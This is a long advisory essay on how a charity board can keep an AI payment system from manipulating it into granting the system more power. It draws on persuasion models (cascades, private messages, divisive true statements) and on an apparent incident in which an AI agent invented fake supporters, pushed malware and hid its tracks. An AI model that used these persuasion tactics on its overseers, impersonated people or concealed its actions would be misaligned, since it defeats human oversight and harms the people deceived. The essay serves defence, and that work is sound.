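In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss questions with three AI agents in a group chat and tracked how their opinions changed during the conversation. On factual questions, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents opposed the participant from the start, and confidence rose quickly too. Opinions changed least when one agent opposed the participant and two agreed.

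In another version, one agent opposed the participant at first, and the other two joined it one at a time. Confidence rose more slowly but finished higher than in the group with a lone opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence, even when nobody has added any. The payment system could imitate this pattern by having one agent start as a skeptic and then appear to be convinced. This might not always work, since some participants suspected the agents were coordinating and held on to their views more firmly. On questions of value, the differences between the groups were smaller and less consistent.

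### First judgments, kept from the AI

The consultation procedure already has members write down their views before they open the system's briefing. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did this too, and many still abandoned correct answers. Writing a view down therefore doesn't make anyone immune, but it preserves a judgment that the system hasn't influenced. The board can count these notes as a trial vote and look more closely if a motion that failed in that count later passes.

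Members should not show their notes to the AI, because it may repeat their mistakes back to them. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival exercise and then consulted an assistant. The more of a person's mistakes the assistant repeated, the worse that person's final ranking was.

Separate judgments can also be more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) recombined more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnoses and checks of news headlines, to test a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who were shown the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

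The charity should copy only part of this method. The method did better overall than ordinary AI advice because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, but when the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse. It also gives the AI a vote, which makes little sense when the question is how much power that AI should have.

Earlier AI help may influence a judgment that someone later makes alone. A treasurer who learned all he knows about automatic payments from the payment system won't judge independently just because he doesn't consult it on the day of the vote. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 576 medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In one, novices who trained with AI help became more accurate, even when they later worked without it, but they shared more errors with one another than novices who had AI help only during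 the task. In the other, working with AI help made novices more accurate when they later worked alone and reduced shared errors, so the timing of the help seems to matter.

### Different models for different members

Giving all five members separate accounts with the same assistant would achieve little. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three copies of one model were no more accurate after discussing a question than the average of their separate estimates.

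Deliberately choosing models that differ works better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their differences with other, equally capable groups. The varied groups' majority votes produced fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100 questions, came on a very hard exam, where the varied groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 and left more questions undecided. That tradeoff is acceptable for a board that treats indecision as a no.

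Members may need AI models that differ by more than brand. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the group's independent information from the equivalent of about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The mixed group's vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok on one dataset (91.5 percent against 93.3 percent) but more accurate on another (71.3 percent against 68.0 percent).

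These studies measured unintentional errors, so they may understate how useful another company's model is against deliberate persuasion. That model has no obvious stake in whether the payment system is promoted. This advantage disappears if members paste the system's briefing into their own assistants and ask for an opinion, so they should give the assistants the payment records instead. The charity would also have to pay for more subscriptions. More companies would see its accounts, so it may have to remove donors' and suppliers' names first.

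### One member without AI

The board could ask one member to judge the proposal without AI, since that person may notice things the others' assistants miss. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people often caught malicious intentions that the AI had overlooked.

Her vote protects the charity only if approval requires it. Suppose *c* is 0.5 for the other four members, and the secretary gives way with probability 0.3 regardless of what they do. If all five must agree, the risk from a harmful proposal falls from 15.1 to 4.6 percent. If any four are enough, it stays at 16.5 percent, because a source that persuades the other four can get the proposal approved without her vote. Requiring that the four votes include hers lowers the risk to 5.8 percent.

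That requirement reduces the share of good proposals that pass, from 91 to 83 percent if everyone, including the common source, backs good proposals with probability 0.9. The secretary also becomes a more attractive target for persuasion and has more to read than her colleagues. Staff memos and web pages may contain AI output, which makes AI hard to avoid entirely, so she needs material she can trace to its origin.

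### Original documents

Reading invoices, contracts and bank statements instead of summaries is probably the most useful remedy, because it can also catch omissions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight AI answers all agreed, and found that 13 to 22 percent of those answers were wrong across three sets of questions. Telling the AI to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it counter-evidence from retrieved documents overturned 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the wrong answers and only 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones. People may respond differently, but a board member assigned to argue against the proposal would probably argue better with documents the others haven't seen.

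Reading a 150-page file at two minutes a page would take each member five hours. The board could instead divide the file so that two people read each page, which would take each member two hours. A person, rather than the payment system, must assemble the file. The auditor could request statements directly from the bank and choose some of the invoices at random.

### What a ban on AI would lose

Members would make more mistakes of their own if the board stopped using AI altogether to avoid the danger of shared advice. In the benchmark data that Bennouna analyzed, AI help raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help in checking court cases against legal requirements. People working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement,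 but people with AI help generally did better than either and caught most of the AI's mistakes. Berger and colleagues found that AI advice improved on unaided judgment at every level of skill, though separate judgments were better still.

Those results come from AIs that had nothing to gain from the answer. They are a good reason to let the treasurer use an assistant to look for duplicate invoices, but a weak reason to let the payment system argue to all five members for its own promotion. Banning only that argument would reduce the charity's accuracy very little. The main loss would be information that only the system has about its own performance, and it can supply that as a complete log of its past payment recommendations, including those that people overruled, for the auditor to compare with the bank's records.

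## Preventing capture through key members

Five board members can read different documents and use different assistants but still end up with one opinion, because they listen to one another, and most of all to key members such as the treasurer. Economists have modeled how someone promoting a proposal would choose whom to approach, and their models help show which habits make a board easy to capture.

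### Choosing whom to inform

*Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who wants a group to approve a project. Each member will either gain or lose from it, and nobody knows which at the start. The sponsor controls a detailed report. A member who reads it learns whether she would gain, but reading takes effort. She can reject the project, read the report before deciding, or approve without reading, which Caillaud and Tirole call rubberstamping.

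Her choice depends on how likely she thinks she is to gain. Let *G* be the possible gain, *L* the possible loss and *c* the effort of reading. She is willing to approve without reading if her chance of gaining is at least *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). Reading is worth the effort only if that chance is at least *c* ÷ *G*, and above 1 − *c* ÷ *L* she won't read even a report that someone puts in front of her. If *G* and *L* are equal and *c* is a tenth of each, the three thresholds are 50, 10 and 90 percent.

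The sponsor wants as few members as possible to read the report, because any member who reads it may discover that she would lose from the proposal. If the members won't all approve without reading it, the sponsor's best plan is to give it to the most favorable member whose approval would convince the others. If she reads it and approves, the others approve too, and the sponsor has created a persuasion cascade.

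Suppose a project needs approval from both the treasurer, who has a 40 percent chance of gaining from it, and the secretary, who has a 30 percent chance. Neither would approve it without reading the report. Suppose also that the treasurer gains whenever the secretary does. If he reads the report and approves, her chance of gaining rises to 75 percent (0.3 ÷ 0.4), and she approves without reading it. The project passes 40 percent of the time. If their interests were unrelated, she would learn nothing from his approval. Both would have to read the report, and the project would pass only when both gained, which would happen 12 percent of the time.

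Members with similar interests are easier to win over because one member's approval is evidence for the others, so the sponsor doesn't have to convince them separately. Caillaud and Tirole call the member who provides this evidence the informational pivot. He is the member most favorable to the sponsor among those whose approval would still sway the others. He need not hold the deciding vote, and he may start out opposed.

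An open enthusiast is less useful to the sponsor than a skeptic. If the treasurer's chance of gaining were 70 percent instead of 40, his approval would raise the secretary's chance of gaining only to 43 percent. She would have to read the report herself, and the project would pass 30 percent of the time. A board worried about capture should probably focus more on its respected skeptic than on the member who has wanted automatic payments for years.

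The model also shows that requiring an extra approver can make a project more likely to pass. A secretary with an 8 percent chance of gaining would refuse even to read the report if she decided alone. If a treasurer who has a 15 percent chance, and who again gains whenever she does, must also approve, his approval raises her chance to 53 percent. The project now passes 15 percent of the time. The earlier arithmetic on vetoes left out this effect because it assumed that members decide independently.

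The secretary has good reason to follow the treasurer, since she gains by it on average. Caillaud and Tirole show that, under fairly broad conditions, members never benefit from blocking the sponsor's access to one of them. But the report in their model is hard evidence that shows the reader the truth. A treasurer who has spent an hour talking to the payment system may think he has investigated when he has heard only one side, and the secretary then relies on a check he never made.

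### Keeping members unsure who has checked

A sponsor can do even better by keeping members unsure what their colleagues have done. Suppose each of two members has a 40 percent chance of gaining from a proposal, which rises to 80 percent if the other member gains. If the sponsor shows the report to one of them, the sponsor wins approval 40 percent of the time.

Suppose the sponsor secretly shows the report to the treasurer with probability 0.3125, to the secretary with probability 0.3125, and otherwise to nobody. A member who hasn't received the report hears only that the sponsor is asking for approval. For her, there is a 12.5 percent chance that her colleague has read the report and approved (0.3125 × 0.4), and a 37.5 percent chance that nobody has read it. With gains and losses of 1, following her colleague is worth 0.6 on average in the first case and −0.2 in the second. Weighted by their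 probabilities, the gain and loss are equal, so she is just willing to approve.

The project now passes 62.5 percent of the time, and in three-fifths of those cases nobody has read anything. The scheme would fail if either member asked the other, "Did you read it?" A payment system could benefit from the same confusion without planning anything so elaborate, if each of five busy people assumed that one of the others had checked.

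### A chair who speaks first

A leader's rank can start a cascade even when nobody believes the leader has special knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that the system persuades the chair with probability 0.3 and each of the other four members with probability 0.1. If the chair then argues for the proposal, the probability that each of the others gives way rises to 0.6.

With the chair on its side, a harmful proposal needs two of the other four votes. It gets them with probability 1 − 0.4⁴ − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³, or 82.1 percent. Without the chair it needs three of the four, and it gets those only 0.37 percent of the time. Overall, a majority passes it with probability

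0.3 × 0.821 + 0.7 × 0.0037 = 24.9 percent

If the other four vote before they hear the chair, they supply the two votes only 5.2 percent of the time even when she supports the proposal, and the overall risk falls to 1.8 percent. The risk falls even though nobody has become harder to persuade, because almost all of it came from what the chair said at the start of the meeting.

### Private messages to a bare majority

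An AI system that talks to members separately can also tell them different things. Bayesian persuasion is the theory of what it could gain by doing so. In this theory, a sender decides in advance what evidence to produce in each situation, and the receivers know this policy and update their beliefs rationally.

*Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion* (Duboscq and de Gournay, 2025) works through the standard example of a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can obtain convictions 60 percent of the time by choosing what evidence to gather, even if the judge is perfectly rational. When Duboscq and de Gournay let the judge stray from the best choice, the prosecutor did no better than before.

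The same numbers work for a committee of three that decides by majority. Suppose a proposal is good with probability 0.3, and each member approves it if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The system publicly recommends every good proposal and three-sevenths of the bad ones. The recommended good proposals make up 30 percent of all proposals, and the recommended bad ones make up another 30 percent. A recommended proposal is therefore as likely to be good as bad, which is just enough for members to approve it, so 60 percent of proposals pass.

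With private messages, the system needs to mislead only two members at a time. It still recommends every good proposal to all three, but it recommends each bad proposal to two members chosen at random and advises the third to reject it. Because each member receives only two-thirds of the bad recommendations, the system can push through 50 percent more bad proposals before anyone's messages become less reliable than a coin toss. Bad proposals that pass rise from 30 to 45 percent of all proposals, bringing the total share that passes to 75 percent.

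In general, if a share *g* of proposals is good and approval takes *k* votes out of *n*, the system can win approval 2*g* of the time with public messages and *g*(1 + *n*/*k*) of the time with private ones, both capped at 100 percent. For a board of five with *g* at 0.3, private messages can win approval 80 percent of the time under majority rule, 67.5 percent if four votes are needed and 60 percent if all five are. Under unanimity the system needs every member's vote, so private messages work no better than public ones.

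Members can remove the gain from private messages by comparing them. The system never gives conflicting advice about a good proposal, so conflicting messages reveal a bad one. A system that accounts for this can do no better than a public message, which still succeeds 60 percent of the time.

A very careful member wouldn't even need to compare messages with the others. When a proposal is good, all three members receive a recommendation, and it passes without her vote. When it is bad, only two do, and both must vote yes for it to pass. Her yes vote therefore changes the outcome only when the proposal is bad and she should have voted no. The 75 percent figure assumes that members heed only their own messages and don't reason this way, which seems realistic for a charity board.

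Privacy can give a much larger advantage. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) describes an election with seven voters in which a sender is certain to win with private messages but can't win with public ones. Private messages are also easier to design. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) gives an efficient method for finding the best private messages when winning takes a fixed number of votes, and proves that the best public message is hard even to approximate. That difficulty matters in large elections, but it probably does little to protect a board of five.

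Du, Li and Xu (2026), in *Going Public*, reach a different conclusion about privacy because they drop the assumption that the sender can commit to reporting results honestly. Their chair commissions an investigation openly, but once she has decided to propose a project, she would tell each member whatever was most likely to win his vote. The members know this and ignore her private messages, so the messages gain her nothing. Du and colleagues note that earlier research, which assumed full commitment, found private messages more effective.

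The payment system doesn't fit either case neatly. It has a long record of recommendations, so members may feel they know how far to trust it, much as the judge knows the prosecutor's policy. But nothing commits the system to recommending in the same way when its own powers are at stake. Members who trust it as before may be easier to mislead than the members in either model.

### True statements that divide a committee

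Comparing messages doesn't help when everyone has received the same true message. Suppose automatic payments would save work for two members of a three-person finance committee, a gain of 1 point each, and leave the third to correct the errors, a loss of 3 points. Nobody knows who the third would be, and each member is equally likely. Each therefore expects to lose a third of a point ((1 + 1 − 3) ÷ 3), so all three would reject automatic payments.

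The system then runs an honest trial and publishes the result, which shows that the errors will affect the secretary. The other two now know they will gain, so they vote yes. The proposal passes whichever member the trial identifies, and the committee as a whole always loses 1. The system hasn't lied, hidden anything or spoken to anyone in private.

A lone decider would be slightly safer. The system could win her approval in both cases where she gains and two-thirds of the time when she loses, because her expected gain (2/3 × 1) would then equal her expected loss (2/9 × 3). She would therefore approve 8/9 of the time. A committee that had to be unanimous would never approve. The members' gains and losses always add up to −1, so whatever they believe, at least one of them must expect to lose.

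This is a variant of an example in *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016). There, each of three possible outcomes would benefit a different voter by 1.1 while the other two lose 1 each, so a majority would reject the proposal if they knew the outcome. The politician instead designs a test that rules out only one of the outcomes. That leaves two voters with an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, and both approve. Again the proposal always passes, and on average all three voters are worse off.

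Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, a politician's choice of what to test never makes a majority of voters better off. They also find that voters who rank the possible outcomes in the same order, and who would agree if they knew the truth, all prefer unanimity to any other rule. A politician who has to convince everybody must produce more informative evidence, so strict rules can improve the evidence voters receive as well as giving them more chances to say no.

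Requiring four votes out of five wouldn't solve the problem, because four members could still pass a proposal that burdens the fifth. The board could instead vote on the policy before the trial shows who would lose, or require those who gain to compensate anyone who doesn't. With compensation required, the winners in the committee of three would have no reason to approve the policy, because their combined gain of 2 wouldn't cover the loss of 3.

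Publicity can even help a sponsor whom nobody fully trusts. In the model by Du and colleagues, the chair does strictly better with public messages exactly when two members are "conflicting allies", meaning that each shares some interests with her but they are at odds with each other. Siding openly with one of them makes her believable to that member. A board should therefore be wary when the system publicly sides with one member against another, such as with the treasurer against the secretary.

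### Persuasive, compliant and long-winded members

These models don't specify what makes a member influential in conversation. Most of the direct evidence from 2026 comes from groups of AI agents, some running on AI models now well behind the best.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent make a decision after reading the opinions of five others, and varied how many of the five were told to argue for a wrong answer. On one set of questions, GPT-4o was right 97 percent of the time when none of them argued for a wrong answer and 96 percent when two did. Its accuracy fell to 83 percent when three did and 17 percent when all five did. Accuracy generally fell further when the agents arguing for the wrong answer were more capable.

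A single opponent usually had little effect if it was brief, but long arguments gave it more influence. Psychologists call the human version the dominant speaker effect, in which people who talk more tend to have more say, whether or not they know more. On questions that contained enough information to answer them, one mid-sized model's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when its lone opponent wrote three paragraphs instead of a sentence. This fits the finding that slower, shorter messages made AI less persuasive to people. A board could limit each member, and the payment system, to a one-page argument.

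Forceful speakers aren't always the most effective. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to rank AI models from persuasive to compliant, then had them play Werewolf. In this party game, two secret "wolves" try to eliminate the other players, who discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to expel. With roles assigned at random, the more compliant models won 54 to 57 percent of their games, and the more persuasive ones won 40 to 51 percent.

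Compliance also seemed to help the wolves hide. Wolves played by compliant models won 45 percent of games in two arrangements, while wolves played by persuasive models won 10 percent in two others. But each arrangement had only 20 games, and compliant wolves won just 20 percent in another arrangement. The researchers also ran games with one person and seven AI players. The person's team won 7 of 10 games when the person was an honest player and 8 of 10 when the person was a wolf, but that is too few games to show much about people.

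Still, the result is a warning against looking only for pushy behavior. A payment system that agrees with everyone, takes the minutes and offers to edit the wording may influence the board more than one that argues forcefully. A quiet colleague can also be a key member if everyone accepts their summary.

### Rehearsing with a simulated board

The charity could test its weak points by having AI agents play the five members. Simulated groups can help, but they agree too easily.

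*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used language-model agents to recreate human discussions of a four-card logic puzzle. Each agent started from a real participant's first answer. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1 percent ended in full agreement. The simulated versions did so 85.2 percent of the time in the model's chat mode and 95.6 percent in its reasoning mode. Much of the agreement in chat mode came from agents reading one another's messages, since it fell from 87 to 31 percent when they couldn't see them.

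Agreement also did not mean the agents were right. When Shao replaced the familiar cards with an equivalent set, 98.7 percent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed, and 74 percent of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Simulations seem better at predicting the direction of an effect. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recreated experiments in which groups made foreign-policy decisions. In five of six comparisons, changes such as describing an outcome as lives lost rather than lives saved moved human and simulated groups in the same direction. But on two of the three tasks, the simulated members' final answers were more alike than real people's.

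A rehearsal might therefore suggest whether it matters that the chair speaks first, but it would probably exaggerate how readily the others follow her. It would also be a poor way to predict whether one stubborn trustee would hold out. The 0.6 figure for members who have heard the chair has to come from observing real meetings, if it can be measured at all.

### Secret first votes

The board first needs to identify its key members, and job titles alone won't be enough. For each type of decision, an outsider such as the auditor could ask each member privately, "Whose approval would make you stop checking?" If several members name the same person for payments, that person is a key member for payment decisions, even without formal authority.

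The table compares ways to reduce the risk in the earlier example of the chair. In the row where the board chooses its chair by lot, the system focuses on one member before the draw and persuades that member with probability 0.3.

| Arrangement | Harmful proposal passes, three of five | Harmful proposal passes, four of five |
|---|---|---|
| A known chair argues first | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| The board draws its chair by lot after the campaign | 12.2% | 6.7% |
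| Training makes the chair as hard to persuade as the others | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| The others vote before hearing the chair | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Changing the order of speaking works better than training the chair or requiring a fourth vote, and it takes almost no effort. But the low risk figures hold only if the first votes count. If they are just a straw poll, the chair can speak afterward, the others can change their minds, and the risk goes back up. The rule suggested earlier for vetoes, which makes a no harder to change than a yes, would also help here.

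The first votes should also be secret, at least until everyone has voted. Otherwise the second person to vote may follow the first, and the cascade starts with someone else. The payment system should never see the votes, because it could use a list of who voted no to choose whom to try to influence next. The auditor could collect the votes on paper.

When the chair knows something useful, voting before she speaks makes the board more likely to reject good proposals. Suppose she backs good proposals with probability 0.9, and the others back them with probability 0.7 on their own or 0.9 after she has argued in favor. A majority then passes 96 percent of good proposals if she speaks first and 89 percent if she doesn't. The board can avoid some of these rejections by having her circulate facts and original documents beforehand, without a recommendation.

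### A shared log of contacts

Private messages and doubts about who has checked the documents are both risks because members don't know what their colleagues have seen. They could find this out from a shared log. It should contain the full text of every exchange about the proposal between the system, or any of its agents, and a member or anyone who briefs a member. It should also record who has read the original invoices and contracts, so that nobody approves the proposal because they wrongly assume a colleague has checked them.

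Software that the system can't edit should keep the log automatically, because a busy treasurer will forget to write down a two-minute exchange that may be important. Courts go further and restrict private contact with judges and jurors. The charity can't easily do this because its staff use the system every day, but it can require that any discussion of the system's own powers take place where all five members can read it.

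Members would soon tire of reading the whole log, so one member could read it before the vote and report only the places where the system told people different things. A different member should do this each time, because whoever writes the report also becomes a key member.

A log may also make people less willing to ask the system naive questions, and it would do nothing about the honest trial that turned two members against a third. It also can't stop an ordinary cascade in which one trusted colleague has read the evidence and the others follow. Caillaud and Tirole found that letting members talk to each other need not reduce the sponsor's success in such a cascade, because a member who has read the evidence and expects to gain wants the same outcome as the sponsor. It helps to have a second member read the evidence too, preferably one with different interests.

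### Rotating chairs and choosing members late

Rotation helps only if the system can't predict whose turn is next. A published schedule would let it befriend future chairs months ahead. Drawing the chair by lot at the start of the meeting roughly halves the risk in the example, from 24.9 to 12.2 percent. The board would sometimes have an inexperienced chair, and the lottery wouldn't reduce the treasurer's influence, which comes from knowing the accounts. He should write down his facts and speak last, whoever is chairing.

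The same idea applies to choosing who decides. Suppose the system has won over three people. If they sit on a known board of five, they form a majority. If the charity instead draws five people by lot from a pool of fifteen that includes those three, the chance that all three are chosen is only 2.2 percent.

Choosing members late works better against a human lobbyist, who has time to meet only a few people in the pool, than against an AI system that can talk to all fifteen. If the system has persuaded six of them, it has a 28.7 percent chance of getting a majority of the panel. Late selection therefore has to be combined with keeping the system away from the pool, or at least logging its contacts with people in it.

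A charity usually can't replace its trustees just before a vote, but it can leave smaller roles unfilled until they are needed. It could draw the second signatory for a large payment from four qualified people once the invoice arrives, or wait until the meeting is called to choose the member who will argue against the proposal. People chosen this way start out unprepared and need a few days with the original documents, because otherwise the quickest way for them to catch up would be to ask the payment system for a summary.

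## Verifying that colleagues and supporters are real people

A shared log, a secret ballot and a second signature all depend on the participants being real and being who they appear to be. False peers would undermine these safeguards, whether through a forged note from the secretary or an online forum full of invented finance officers.

Forged notes could change a board's decision even if each had only a weak effect. Suppose each member of a five-person board receives a note saying that a colleague now supports a harmful proposal, and this raises the member's chance of voting for it from 30 to 40 percent. The chance that the proposal passes by majority vote rises from 16.3 to 31.7 percent. If four votes are required, it rises from 3.1 to 8.7 percent. Nobody has measured how forged notes affect a real board, but an AI agent has already invented supporters to put pressure on a real person.

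### An agent that made up its own supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed the case in August 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data, in a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

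In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. Anyone could read the project's code and propose changes, but a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, had to approve them. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

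A maintainer recognized the agent's code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public, who was also suspicious, examined code from the agent by running it in a secure, isolated environment. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's account, adds that this person warned the maintainers, and that the agent then created another account, under an invented identity, to vouch for the change. The agent was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its computing allowance. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

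The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by exceeding its limits. Nobody had specifically told the agent not to deceive people. The software developer Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under such conditions.

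That criticism of the test is fair, but it doesn't explain the deception. Nobody had asked for fake identities, and in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere. A charity's payment system with an email account and orders to reduce delays could invent a supporter, but these 122 runs can't show how often that would happen.

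### Two further investigations

In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model had done this. One question was whether it knew that the maintainers were real, since it often said they were simulated characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that its reasons for saying so were often bad. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human who uses such assistants would have the same file.

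The investigators then replayed the episode in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With more of this evidence, the model more often said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the notes also included instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

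The board could therefore learn little by asking the payment system whether it would ever impersonate a trustee, because a reassuring answer might not reliably predict what the system does halfway through a difficult task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also relied on replays. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started early in the episode. The figure fell to 13 percent when researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent if the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum had set in, in which case a safeguard would help most before the first fake message is sent.

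Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of replays. AISI cautions that these models more often said they were being evaluated, so they may behave better only when they suspect a test.

### Telling people from AI in a chat

The maintainer could reject the code without knowing who was behind the accounts. Recognizing an artificial supporter from conversation alone appears to be much harder.

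In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), Yan, Jin and colleagues had 786 people work by text chat in groups of three. They ranked items for a survival exercise, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote something creative. The researchers did not tell participants that some of their teammates were AI agents. Afterward, participants made 1,572 judgments about whether each teammate was human.

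| Teammate | Judged to be AI | Judged to be human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgments) | 31.7% | 52.3% | 16.1% |
| Human (887 judgments) | 27.6% | 55.8% | 16.6% |

The difference between the two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Even if it were real, it would be almost useless. If one in five members of the finance officers' forum is an AI, then at these rates a member the treasurer judges to be an AI has a 22 percent chance of being one, compared with 19 percent for a member he judges to be human.

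Knowing more about AI didn't help. Among the 349 participants with a score on an AI literacy test, the correlation between that score and accuracy was 0.075, which could be due to chance. Age and education made no clear difference either, and the researchers found no small group of skilled detectors among the participants.

Software could use clues in the chats to separate AI from humans very accurately. People instead were suspicious of quick, fluent or scripted-sounding replies, which had little to do with whether the writer was an AI. A charity might try detection software, but a program that recognizes the agents in these chats could fail on others, especially those designed to avoid detection.

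The treasurer has some advantages over these participants, who were talking to strangers and had no particular reason to suspect an AI until the researchers asked. He has known the secretary for years and might notice if she suddenly acted out of character. But an AI system that has handled her correspondence has plenty of examples to imitate. It could also gain trust by being pleasant. On a seven-point scale, participants gave supportive AI agents an average trust rating of 5.57, compared with 4.87 for argumentative ones and 5.47 for human teammates.

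### How many AI agents it takes to change a group

Undetected agents might also affect how a group reaches agreement. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, participants spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape. In each round, they saw a randomly assigned partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. The researchers varied the proportion of AI agents and measured how alike the final descriptions were.

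| Share of AI agents | Agreement compared with an all-human group | Who adapted to whom |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 8.0% higher | Agents seemed to move more toward the humans' wording |
| 33.3% | 23.1% lower | Humans moved more, but neither side adapted fully |
| 50% | 14.5% lower | The same |
| 75% | About 4% higher | Humans adopted the agents' way of describing the shape |

A few agents helped people agree, a moderate number made agreement harder, and a large majority led the group to adopt the agents' style of description. The final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" when humans led, but listed triangles and squares when agents did. Even when agents made up only a third of the group, they contributed 60.7 percent of the words in the final descriptions.

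The agents could gain this influence without plotting because they started out with similar wording and changed it less than the humans did. People kept meeting the same phrases and tended to give in to them, much as they can with several openly artificial advisers. When the researchers told agents making up a third of the group to keep their own wording, agreement fell by a further 9.6 percent, but the agents gained more influence over the ideas.

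Unlike a policy decision, describing a shape puts no money at risk, and these agents had no proposal to promote. Only three agents took part at the lowest proportion. These results don't show that a forum is safe when less than an eighth of its participants are AI, since one false peer with a forged report could do more damage than several agents describing triangles. It is safer to conclude that the board can't tell from smooth agreement who produced it, because groups with 12.5 and 75 percent agents agreed about equally well, for nearly opposite reasons.

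### Two frauds by human beings

People were inventing colleagues before AI agents did, and two cases from 2024 show what each kind of check can catch.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most versions of the Linux operating system. For years it depended largely on one volunteer, Lasse Collin. In 2021 an account called Jia Tan began contributing useful work. Other accounts, which many investigators believe were fake, then complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. He gave Jia Tan a growing role, and in early 2024 new versions contained a hidden backdoor that could have let its makers into many servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

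Collin had reason to trust Jia Tan, who had done good work for two years. The account might well have passed a check that a real person was behind it, because at least one probably was. Freund's discovery didn't depend on knowing who Jia Tan was.

The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to a fraud that used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of its staff. A finance employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call and saw deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers. The fraud came to light after the employee contacted head office.

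The employee was right to be suspicious at first, but dropped the suspicion after seeing a group of familiar faces. Making the same call to head office before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

### AI swarms and manufactured majorities

In January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues described a broader version of the danger in the *Science* article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. Older networks of automated accounts were fairly easy to find because they tended to repeat the same messages. The article describes swarms of AI agents that each keep a stable identity and remember past conversations. They could join real communities, adapt their wording to each one, test which messages work, and coordinate with little human supervision.

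The argument is that such a swarm can influence people without winning a debate, because people judge what is normal or reasonable partly by what others around them seem to think. If hundreds of apparently unrelated accounts take the same view, a reader may conclude that most people hold it, even if no single post persuades her. The swarm could also fill the web with text that later AI models learn from, so that a chatbot repeats the manufactured consensus to people who never saw the original posts.

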